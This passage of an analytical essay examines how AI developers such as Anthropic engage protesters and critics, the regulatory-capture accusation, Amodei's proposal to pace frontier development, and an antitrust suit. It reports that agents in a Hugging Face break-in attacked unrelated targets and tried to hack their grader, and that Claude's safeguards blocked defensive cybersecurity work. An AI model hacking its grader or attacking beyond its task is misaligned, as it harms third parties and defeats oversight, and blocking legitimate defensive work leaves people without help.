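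If the theory is right, persuading other people is part of Anthropic's purpose, because rivals are unlikely to copy a safeguard they do not understand and lawmakers cannot require one they have never heard of. A developer that only wanted to sell software could leave public argument to its press office.

However, under the theory, Anthropic has more reason to persuade rivals and lawmakers than protesters. The theory also limits what Anthropic can concede. Reichstadter wanted the company to stop, but if it did, it would soon fall behind the frontier and, in Amodei's view, lose most of its influence. Even if Amodei had answered him fully and honestly, the conversation would have had no real chance of changing the company's course.

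The evidence for the theory is mixed. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that this does not prove Anthropic was the cause, since all the companies faced similar pressure from regulators. Amodei's reply to Calvin lists safety measures that cost Anthropic money, and some of them fit the theory badly because rivals have not copied them. He wrote that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes win business by advertising looser ones. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was still the only frontier developer that refused to sell to companies controlled from China.

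Anthropic also supported SB 53, a California law that requires developers to be more open about safety. A law binds rivals even if they wouldn't choose to follow Anthropic's example. The race to the top may therefore work better through legislation than through imitation, which would make public argument more important to its success.

### Why a developer might keep its distance

Executives usually say they welcome debate, so the case against it has to come partly from their statements on other subjects and partly from what observers infer.

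After the attack on his home in April 2026, Sam Altman wrote that he welcomed "good-faith criticism and debate" but wanted people to calm their rhetoric and tactics, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. A week after the attack, Angelo (2026) reported similar remarks by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*. Lehane said some of the talk about AI was irresponsible and had consequences. He described "doomers" as people with a very dark view of humanity, and said the industry's job was to explain why AI would be good for people. Someone who thinks alarming talk causes harm has a reason not to give it a larger audience through public debate, though Lehane did not say OpenAI should refuse to debate anyone.

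In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that no single lab, company or "special interest group" should set the pace of AI, and that democratic governments must determine the rules (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This suggests a respectable reason to decline a protester's invitation to debate. The company answers to elected governments, which represent everyone, and debating protesters privately would give a few people more say than the rest. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, would find this reasoning hard to accept from OpenAI. He points out that the company lobbied against an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, and lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. Critics have good reason to press a company directly if it sends them to the legislature and then lobbies against the laws they ask for.

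Anthropic has acknowledged that speaking about risk at all could hurt the company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". But the warning was written for people buying shares, and it does not explain why nobody came down to the lobby in 2025.

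The legal reasons are mostly inference, though lawyers would recognise them:

- **Securities law.** US law limits how a company may promote its shares outside the prospectus while it is selling them. Anthropic's registration statement had more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. An improvised answer that contradicted any of them could cause trouble. Investors were certainly listening. Amodei's call for limits on the pace of AI unsettled Wall Street while Anthropic was preparing to list, as Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues report in *Growth-slowdown dynamics*.
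- **Antitrust law.** Competitors can break the law by agreeing to restrict what they produce. A chief executive who promised on stage to pause if the others did might supply a plaintiff with evidence of such an agreement.
- **Liability law.** If a model harms someone, the victim's lawyers can quote what the company's leaders said about its dangers.

Amodei argued in public anyway. He wrote his reply to Calvin in the weeks before the listing. On 26 November, a week after the listing, he responded to an Axios article with a long post on X denying that he wanted humans to give up their free will to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Lawyers can review a post like that before it goes out, but not an answer in a live debate, so the legal risk is a better argument against debating live than against replying in writing.

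A debate can also give a fringe claim more standing than it deserves. If Amodei shared a stage with Stop AI, viewers might conclude that the serious choices were to carry on as now or to ban almost all work with neural networks. Live debate also favours fluent speakers. A critic can make five accusations in a minute, and the executive may need ten minutes and some confidential information to answer one of them properly. But not every critic is a fringe figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who spoke at the rally on the day of Anthropic's listing, had worked at OpenAI and testified before Congress. A developer worried about giving weak critics credibility could choose to answer critics like him instead.

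Staff safety is a more practical concern. After the threat against OpenAI's offices in November 2025 and the attack on Altman's home, any security team would hesitate to let executives meet strangers who believe they may kill everyone. Someone who takes that concern seriously could still see no obstacle to answering in writing.

### Why activists might refuse

Some campaigners worry more about being co-opted than about being ignored. Co-optation means weakening a critic by giving it access, money or status without granting what it asks. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, an evaluator who depends on a developer for access may begin to leave things out of a report without noticing.

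Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks that this has already happened to much of the AI safety community. She told Liron Shapira, a podcaster and member of her group, that people feel Anthropic gives them a seat at the table and do not want to admit how much they depend on it. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she compares their position to that of a bank regulator whose office is inside the bank and whose friends all work there.

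Her example was Mowshowitz. She says she asked him when he would write about Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, and he replied that he would when the company had "a minute to breathe". That does sound like someone making allowances for a friend. But if Anthropic has captured him, it has gained little from it. The issue of his newsletter that praised Amodei's reply also called Anthropic's safety culture inadequate and judged a leaked Anthropic draft bill not clearly better than passing nothing.

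ControlAI objects instead that a company can use public statements to satisfy its critics without doing what they want. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, and that the company would take unspecified actions to help make this possible. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* describes such statements as a deliberate way to please opposing audiences without making concrete commitments. Supporters of a pause can read the statement as sympathetic, while investors can see that nothing has changed.

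A reader who replied to *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* on the forum LessWrong thought this criticism unfair. The reader argued that Anthropic had explained at length how competition and uncertainty limited what it could promise, and that a person can be excited by AI's benefits and still want to reduce its dangers. Both descriptions could be true, because a company may sincerely mean something that also suits its interests. A later commitment specific enough for outsiders to check would help distinguish sincerity from self-interest.

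Activists also have limited time. Elmore has moved from San Francisco to Washington, and her group has shifted some effort from protests at company offices to helping voters talk to their representatives. She thinks governments should decide what happens to AI, which is close to OpenAI's stated position, but she wants them to agree on a treaty to pause it. Time with a member of Congress could achieve more than time with Amodei, because it could contribute to a law that binds every developer instead of changing one company at best.

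The risk of co-optation is a good reason to put officials first, but a weaker reason to refuse a developer's offer of a public debate. Co-optation usually works through favours such as jobs, grants, access to models and private conversations that a critic hopes to keep having. A public debate offers few of these, and the audience can see whether the critic has softened their criticism. Refusing one would also be awkward for a movement that accuses companies of not explaining themselves.

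### Shaming the people who work there

Elmore not only refuses talks but also publicly criticises people who take jobs at AI companies. She told Shapira that she had called Joe Carlsmith, who recently joined Anthropic, a "sellout". She thinks nobody who works there can be serious about safety.

She argues that polite questions don't change such people's minds because they have an answer ready. If she gently asks whether they have considered the dangers, they say that they have thought about AI safety for ten years and explain why Anthropic has to exist. She thinks shame might get past that answer and make them look at their own motives. She also rejects the convention of giving people the benefit of the doubt. She says the industry depends on it because it lets everyone put off judging dangerous conduct until it is too late.

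The practical argument for stigma is that developers need a small number of very skilled people, many of whom want to think well of themselves. Samin writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people build more capable models at Anthropic because they believe having it at the frontier is good for the world, and that they would not do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If that is right, Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts staff whom money alone would not, and damaging that reputation would slow the company's work, which a march does not do.

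PauseAI, the international organisation, takes nearly the opposite approach. It says that personal attacks are unethical and that it would avoid them even if they worked. It wants to build trust with everyone involved, including the industry. It also has a practical reason to be courteous. Its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers spent years in the technology industry before leaving in alarm, and an engineer with similar doubts may find it easier to join a group that has not called him a sellout.

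Shapira has a narrower objection, which is that Elmore claims to know that a person's real motive is insecurity or a wish to belong. Such guesses will sometimes be wrong, and people who resent them may stop listening to the moral argument. He thinks it fair to tell someone that taking a job at an AI company is morally wrong, and he credits Elmore with saying so when few others would. Elmore replied that motives drive what people do, so critics have to be free to discuss them, but she conceded that she speculates more than the rules of debate allow. She has also stopped accepting replies on X because they took up too much of her time and made her angry. A chief executive might give the same reasons for not answering protesters.

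Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing helped start the field of AI safety, objected more strongly. According to Elmore, he compared her actions to executing prisoners of war. She found the comparison baffling, since she was only using words and the people she criticised were still building AI. He may have meant that employees have less reason to leave if they expect contempt from the movement even afterwards, just as soldiers have less reason to surrender if they expect to be shot.

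Another problem is that shame works best on people with a conscience. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, 20 of whom worry about extinction, and a campaign of stigma persuades 10 of those 20 to resign but only 2 of the other 80. Losing 12% of its researchers may slow the company down. But the share of researchers who are worried has fallen from 20% to about 11%, so anyone inside who argues for caution has fewer allies.

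Those allies may matter. The lab employees who signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI down included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Elmore would probably answer that she wants to take away the sort of comfort people get from signing a letter and going back to work. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many people have left AI companies or turned down jobs there, and what persuaded them. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is only one case, so it cannot show whether shame or friendly argument works better in general.

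### A hunger striker asks for a meeting

People who argue about whether developers should "engage" often mean different things by the word. A company has to choose whom to answer, which question to take up, whether to answer in public, who will speak for it, and whether that speaker will have the power to change anything. Reichstadter's letter raised all of these choices. The table compares it with two later requests to Amodei, one from the marchers of March 2026 and one from Greg Casar, a member of Congress, about security incidents involving Anthropic's models.

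| | Reichstadter, September 2025 | Marchers, March 2026 | Casar, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who asked** | One man on a fast | Nearly 200 protesters | A member of Congress |
| **Form of answer** | A meeting in person | A public promise | A written reply with records |
| **Main question** | What gives Amodei the right to risk lives? | Will Anthropic pause if its rivals do? | What did the models do? |
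| **What Anthropic could grant by itself** | An explanation | The promise, but not the rivals' part | The answers and the records |

Anthropic could not meet everyone who asked. Hirsch and colleagues found that even some smaller investors failed to get a meeting with its management before the listing. Casar got a reply two weeks after he wrote, but he called it insufficient because Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for or fully answered most of his questions, according to Casar (2026). In October 2025, soon after Reichstadter's fast ended, Amodei published a statement that answered claims of political bias in Anthropic's models and cited two outside studies. Companies normally attend first to people who can affect their laws, sales or share price. But Reichstadter based his claim to an explanation on a risk that everyone faces. If he was right that Amodei owed him an explanation,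 Amodei also owed it to the public and could have published it.

Reichstadter asked why Amodei personally thought he was entitled to go ahead, so sending a safety researcher down to the pavement in Amodei's place would not have been enough. A researcher could have answered a question about how Anthropic tests its models, since that answer is right or wrong whoever gives it. When Michaël Trazzi began his own fast in London, he made it easier for Google DeepMind to reply. *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind* gives his statement, which he addressed to the company's management, directors and employees, so many people there could have answered it.

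In a private meeting, Amodei could have spoken more frankly and admitted doubts without worrying about headlines. But nobody else could have judged his reasons or held him to them later, and co-optation is most likely in private. A published answer or a recorded meeting would have been more useful to the other people at risk.

Reichstadter told The San Francisco Standard that he had three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to bring about an international halt, and that Amodei explain why he believed he had the right to risk human lives. A conversation can meet only the last demand. Anthropic could have lobbied for a treaty, but governments would have had to sign it. Amodei could have agreed to the meeting while saying in advance that he would not discuss stopping, and Reichstadter would then have known that his fast could get him only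 a meeting on those terms.

A company that meets with someone because he is fasting encourages others to fast. But if Amodei owed Reichstadter an explanation, he owed it before the fast began, and he could have met that obligation by publishing one for everyone, which would not have rewarded the tactic.

Anthropic's relative openness also helped make it a target. In the LessWrong discussion of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, one participant thought a meeting was much more likely at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and noted that Amodei had often spoken publicly about the risks and would look inconsistent if he acted against the strike. If activists press hardest on the company most likely to answer, other companies will learn to say less. Activists could avoid this by making the same request of every developer. In March 2026, marchers including Reichstadter did so, asking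 for a public commitment instead of a meeting.

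## The charge that AI safety advocacy is regulatory capture

Anthropic's openness about the dangers of AI has made it a target for people who want it to stop. It has also led investors and officials who want less regulation to accuse the company of frightening the public to get rules that protect its business. Their accusation draws on an economic theory about why industries seek regulation.

### Stigler, bootleggers and Baptists

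In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and gains most from it, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. A state can help an industry by subsidizing it, keeping out new rivals, holding back substitutes for its product or fixing its prices. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, approved no new major carrier in 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson. Taxes on margarine also helped butter producers.

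Voters put up with this because each loses so little. Suppose a rule costs 300 million people $1 a year each and gives three companies $100 million each. Hardly anyone would fight the rule to save a dollar, but each company would spend millions to keep it. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to have looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

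He also thought that the state's help has drawbacks for an industry. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, official procedures are slow, and outsiders gain a say in the industry's decisions. A company that seeks regulation must therefore expect the benefits to outweigh these drawbacks.

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation inside the US government, added moralists to this account. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in some American states. Baptists supported the bans on religious grounds, which gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. This could work even if the two groups never met and the Baptists were sincere.

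Sincerity does not answer the charge of capture, because Amodei may believe everything he writes about catastrophe and Anthropic may still profit from the rules he asks for, which would make the company both Baptist and bootlegger. But that profit would not prove the charge either, because capture also requires that the public lose. In the 1980s, for example, DuPont came to support international limits on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It was the largest maker of those chemicals and was well placed to sell substitutes, but the limits were still good for the ozone layer.

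A rule's details are often more revealing than its supporters' motives. From the late 1970s, US law in effect made new coal power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to keep their customers. A plain limit on emissions could have cleaned the air more cheaply, but it would not have protected those producers.

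### The accusation against Anthropic

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists truly believed that AI threatened humanity, while the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He suspected that some of the Baptists were bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks and activist groups paid them to criticise AI. He compared the likely result to that of the banking reforms after 2008, which in his view had left the biggest banks bigger.

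David Sacks, another venture capitalist, directed the accusation at Anthropic while he was Donald Trump's adviser on AI. In May 2025 he said on a podcast that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic exaggerated them beyond the evidence and had an agenda. That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a highly partisan account that quotes him at length. He said Anthropic's lobbying threatened America's AI start-ups.

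Amodei replied later that month in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

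The revenue exemption answers Sacks better than the point about customers does. Most of those start-ups build products on models like Claude, and Anthropic wants as many of them as possible. But a start-up that trains its own frontier model is a competitor, and a company can welcome customers while hoping that its competitors stay small. The exemption protects a new competitor until its revenue exceeds the limit, but it doesn't help a big company such as Meta, which the critics also see as a victim.

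By August 2026 the dispute had moved on to testing models before their release. Sacks attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-run body that polices American stockbrokers, and said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind it. He called the claim that the industry would regulate itself "a total fig leaf", because the body would report to the government and approve models. He also called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited for approval. Amodei also thinks that governments are slow. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's ancient and very slow walking tree, but he wants them to act faster, whereas Sacks wants them not to interfere.

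Sacks and Andreessen also have financial interests, since venture capitalists profit when young companies grow. Andreessen's firm has invested in Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models. Stigler's theory applies to opponents of rules as well as their proponents, and having an interest does not show that either side's argument is wrong.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to them. Once an open-weight model is good enough for a job, any company with the right computers can offer it, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. A closed-model company then struggles to charge more for the same job. In Stigler's terms, open-weight models are a substitute for closed ones, as margarine was for butter, and a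 limit on them would let closed-model companies keep their prices up.

In his Townhall column, Erickson says the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones and argues that the gap will close unless Washington keeps it open. He names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose. He also discloses that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote nearly all of the column at his request. Claude's authorship adds no weight to the argument, because language models can argue most positions when asked.

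The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds a case from the summer of 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could not use Claude to analyse the attack because Claude's safeguards blocked cybersecurity work, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. The case shows that open models can help defenders and that a rule against them would make some defensive work harder as well as raise prices, but not that they help defenders more than attackers, who can download the same files.

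Amodei addressed open-weight models in a post in July 2026. The next month, in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, he called the choice between regulation and wide distribution of AI a false one. It is false in that a law could cover only the most dangerous models and leave everyone free to publish the rest, but for the most dangerous models the conflict is real. A developer that sells access can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and withdraw a faulty model. It can do none of these things once it has published the model's weights, and users can train the safeguards away. A rule requiring developers to show that criminals cannot use a model to make a biological weapon would apply equally to all of them, yet an open-weight developer may be unable to comply. Keeping such a model from being published is what a good rule would do if the danger is real, but if it is not, closed-model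 companies would have got rid of their cheapest competitors with no gain in safety.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The accusation reached its widest audience in September 2026, after *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that competing developers slow down together. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

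He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He was not asking anyone to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a third-party evaluator, an outside body such as METR that tests models or reviews safety claims, the access of an employee. The evaluators check that the company follows its own safety practices, and they report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
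2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Because such talks could break antitrust law, Amodei wanted the US government to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

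Amodei considered regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, since it would bind even unwilling companies. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He had to offer this assurance because no competitor would join a plan that made it lose its position, but it looked like an admission to anyone who already suspected a cartel.

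Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed the proposal within 48 hours, and Altman also committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler would answer that they seek regulation that hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. Chinese state media made a similar accusation about countries rather than companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

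Other critics doubted that the plan could work, whatever its motive. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that Amodei wanted the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China, by restricting chip sales and stopping Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones. The article cites a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints, and the laggard stops sprinting if it fears catastrophe more, but not if it has fewer chips. Amodei also took the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, as a model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement. Such a limit would be harder to verify, because satellites can count missiles but cannot see inside a data centre.

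### Sacks tells them to go ahead

Sacks, by then chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered on 13 September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. He told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down, arguing that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and so needed nobody's permission. He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", that METR was independent of Anthropic, or that evaluators had to police competitors who were not at the frontier. If the companies made their preferred rules a condition of slowing down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

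He also denied that they needed an approval process that "supersedes product liability", the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. Erickson's column develops this point and notes that Amodei's essay does not mention liability at all. An audit costs roughly the same whatever a product does, so a large company can afford it more easily than a small one, while liability grows with the harm. A developer that wanted the state's approval as a shield against lawsuits would look very much like Stigler's airlines. But liability alone would not achieve everything Amodei wants. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a company can pay no more than it owns, so the threat of damages does not fully deter a disaster that would cost many times that amount.

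The American Conservative argues that developers could profit from a slowdown even if it did not keep out new competitors. Frontier developers spend heavily on training because their competitors do. Suppose two of them each spend $20 billion a year, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $10 billion, each saves $10 billion and neither loses customers to the other. The magazine compares Amodei's plan to a Depression-era proposal by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for the government to help industries organise to keep prices high. Swope's plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees, so an exemption for small companies does not by itself show that a plan is harmless.

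But if only the leaders slowed down, they would soon lose their lead. If they moved at half speed and open-weight developers four months behind kept going at full speed, the gap would close in eight months. Leaders who wanted to protect their profits would therefore insist that the rules also bind the developers behind them. So would leaders who wanted to prevent a catastrophe, because an unsafe model is just as dangerous when a follower builds it. But safety requires the rules to bind followers only once their models become dangerous, whereas a cartel would want to burden them long before that.

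### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say the four companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is Amodei's public essay of 12 September and the public replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis the same day. They trace the alleged coordination to the July letter in which employees of several labs wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

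The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and that the companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The second concession follows US law, which generally protects attempts to persuade the government even when the aim is to hurt competitors. The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which competitors replace individual responsibility with collective restraint.

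To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Companies may lawfully act alike after reading each other's statements, and four executives can praise an idea on the same day without promising each other anything. Altman's reply could help either side. He wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin work on giving the public confidence in its safety, which might describe a joint plan or a decision to act alone. In November the judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate its case from the others (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), without deciding whether the companies broke the law.

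The suit weakens one part of Sacks's argument. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and five days later subscribers sued over a much milder alleged agreement. Even if the subscribers lose, a company's lawyers would have reason to warn against discussing such agreements. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had argued in March that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages frontier labs from cooperating on safety. Amodei's request for a waiver therefore had an honest explanation.

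That does not make the waiver a good idea. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao, two critics of monopoly power, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer their own way to structure safety talks. Once competitors may discuss how fast they will move, someone has to make sure that they do not also discuss prices.

### Capture by weakening the rules

Critics who want stricter regulation also accuse developers of capture, but they mean that companies use their influence to keep rules weak. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this "corrosive capture" and distinguishes it from capture that keeps out competitors. Critics often cite OpenAI's lobbying against SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act as an example.

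In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argued that Amodei's essay might leave the industry in charge of itself. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse and was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he objected to giving so much power to the head of the company that was winning the race.

The White House accord on "super intelligence" that AI company leaders signed on 29 September supports his worry more than Sacks's, because it creates no barrier to new competitors and doesn't make any developer slow down. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord calls for internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump.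 Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

Anthropic faces this second accusation too. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that a draft bill the company had shared with Congress would preempt, or override, much state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. In 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, but he also said he preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws. A uniform law can be stricter or weaker than the state laws it replaces.

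In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed what he wanted such a law to contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He called these a minimum and opposed broad preemption, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also called a pause infeasible and undesirable, so his plan would still disappoint the protesters outside his office.

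### What each charge predicts

If critics count both a company's support for a rule and its opposition to one as capture, no evidence could clear the company. The charges become testable only when critics state in advance which rules a company will support and what will happen after those rules pass. The table gives these predictions for both charges, along with what to expect from a company that puts public safety ahead of its profits.

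| | Capture to keep out competitors | Capture to weaken rules | Safety ahead of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules it supports** | Rules that burden competitors more than itself | Voluntary or easily met rules | Rules that reduce danger, even if they burden itself most |
| **Developers behind the frontier** | Wants rules to bind them early | Wants light rules for everyone | Wants rules to bind them once their models are dangerous |
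| **Product liability** | Wants official approval to replace it | Wants limits on it | Accepts it alongside other rules |
| **State laws** | Wants one federal licence that few can get | Wants a weak federal law to override them | Wants federal law to set a minimum |
| **After the law passes** | Fewer new competitors, higher prices | Little change in conduct | Better safeguards, no needless barriers to entry |

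A company can engage in more than one kind of capture, so evidence for one kind is not evidence against the other. Stigler's theory suggests that a developer would support rules that hurt its competitors and resist rules that hurt itself, perhaps in the same bill.

Sacks's proposed test was whether the companies slowed down without getting the rules they wanted. A unilateral slowdown would be good evidence of sincerity, but a refusal would prove little, because a company that sincerely feared losing the frontier to a more reckless competitor would refuse to slow down alone, just as one that only wanted a cartel would. A request for written rules also revealed little in a year when the government was restricting models case by case. Fortune reported that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. Any company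 treated like that might want a law simply to know what it was allowed to do.

A company's motives would be clearer if its competitive position changed. If Anthropic fell behind and still asked for speed limits on frontier development, the limits would no longer be protecting its lead. If OpenAI or Google supported strict rules only while it was ahead, that would suggest it wanted the rules to protect its lead. Investors' reactions offer another test now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. When a bill Anthropic supports becomes more likely to pass, its share price should rise relative to the market if investors expect the law to keep out competitors, and fall if they expect it mainly to slow Anthropic down.

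## Whether protest changes what developers do

Investors' reactions are also the best-measured effect of protest on companies. Between 1962 and 1990 the New York Times reported 342 protests against American companies with publicly traded shares. One way to tell whether a protest hurt a company is to compare each day's return on its shares with the return that their usual relation to the market would predict:

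abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

The numbers *a* and *b* describe how the shares behaved over an earlier period of 239 days. The abnormal returns from 20 days before each protest to 5 days after it add up to an average loss of about 1%. The count starts early because news of a planned protest often leaks. The average loss falls to 0.4% without the fifth of protests that coincided with other big company news, such as a merger or an earnings announcement. For a company worth $1.7 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, a 0.4% loss would be nearly $7 billion.

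The subject of a protest mattered more than the size of the crowd. Returns were about 4 percentage points lower when protesters raised a labour issue and about 5.5 points lower when they raised a consumer one, presumably because a company depends on its workers and customers. Larger crowds, more sponsoring groups and calls for a boycott made no clear difference. Each paragraph of coverage in the New York Times lowered returns by about a tenth of a point, though companies that had already received a lot of coverage lost less.

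Judging by these figures, AI safety campaigners can't expect much help from the stock market. Their main grievance isn't about pay or faulty products, and Anthropic is already one of the most written-about companies in the world. It also had no publicly traded shares during the marches of spring and summer 2026.

### Which boycotts win

A company can lose value without giving protesters anything. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined which companies conceded to boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (37%) conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already fallen.

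In a later study, King (2011) examined 133 boycotts of 177 companies from the same years. About 25% won a concession, according to Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). The average target's share price fell by 0.5% after the announcement and by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage. The two studies found different success rates because they used different samples. Both rates are probably too high for boycotts in general, because neither sample could include boycotts that no national newspaper reported.

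The threat to sales seems to matter less than the threat to reputation. King says in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that a typical boycott has little effect on revenue. More recent data on shop visits and card payments at over 500 companies, from 2018 to 2020, also suggest this. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* reports that consumer campaigns rarely succeed and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company.

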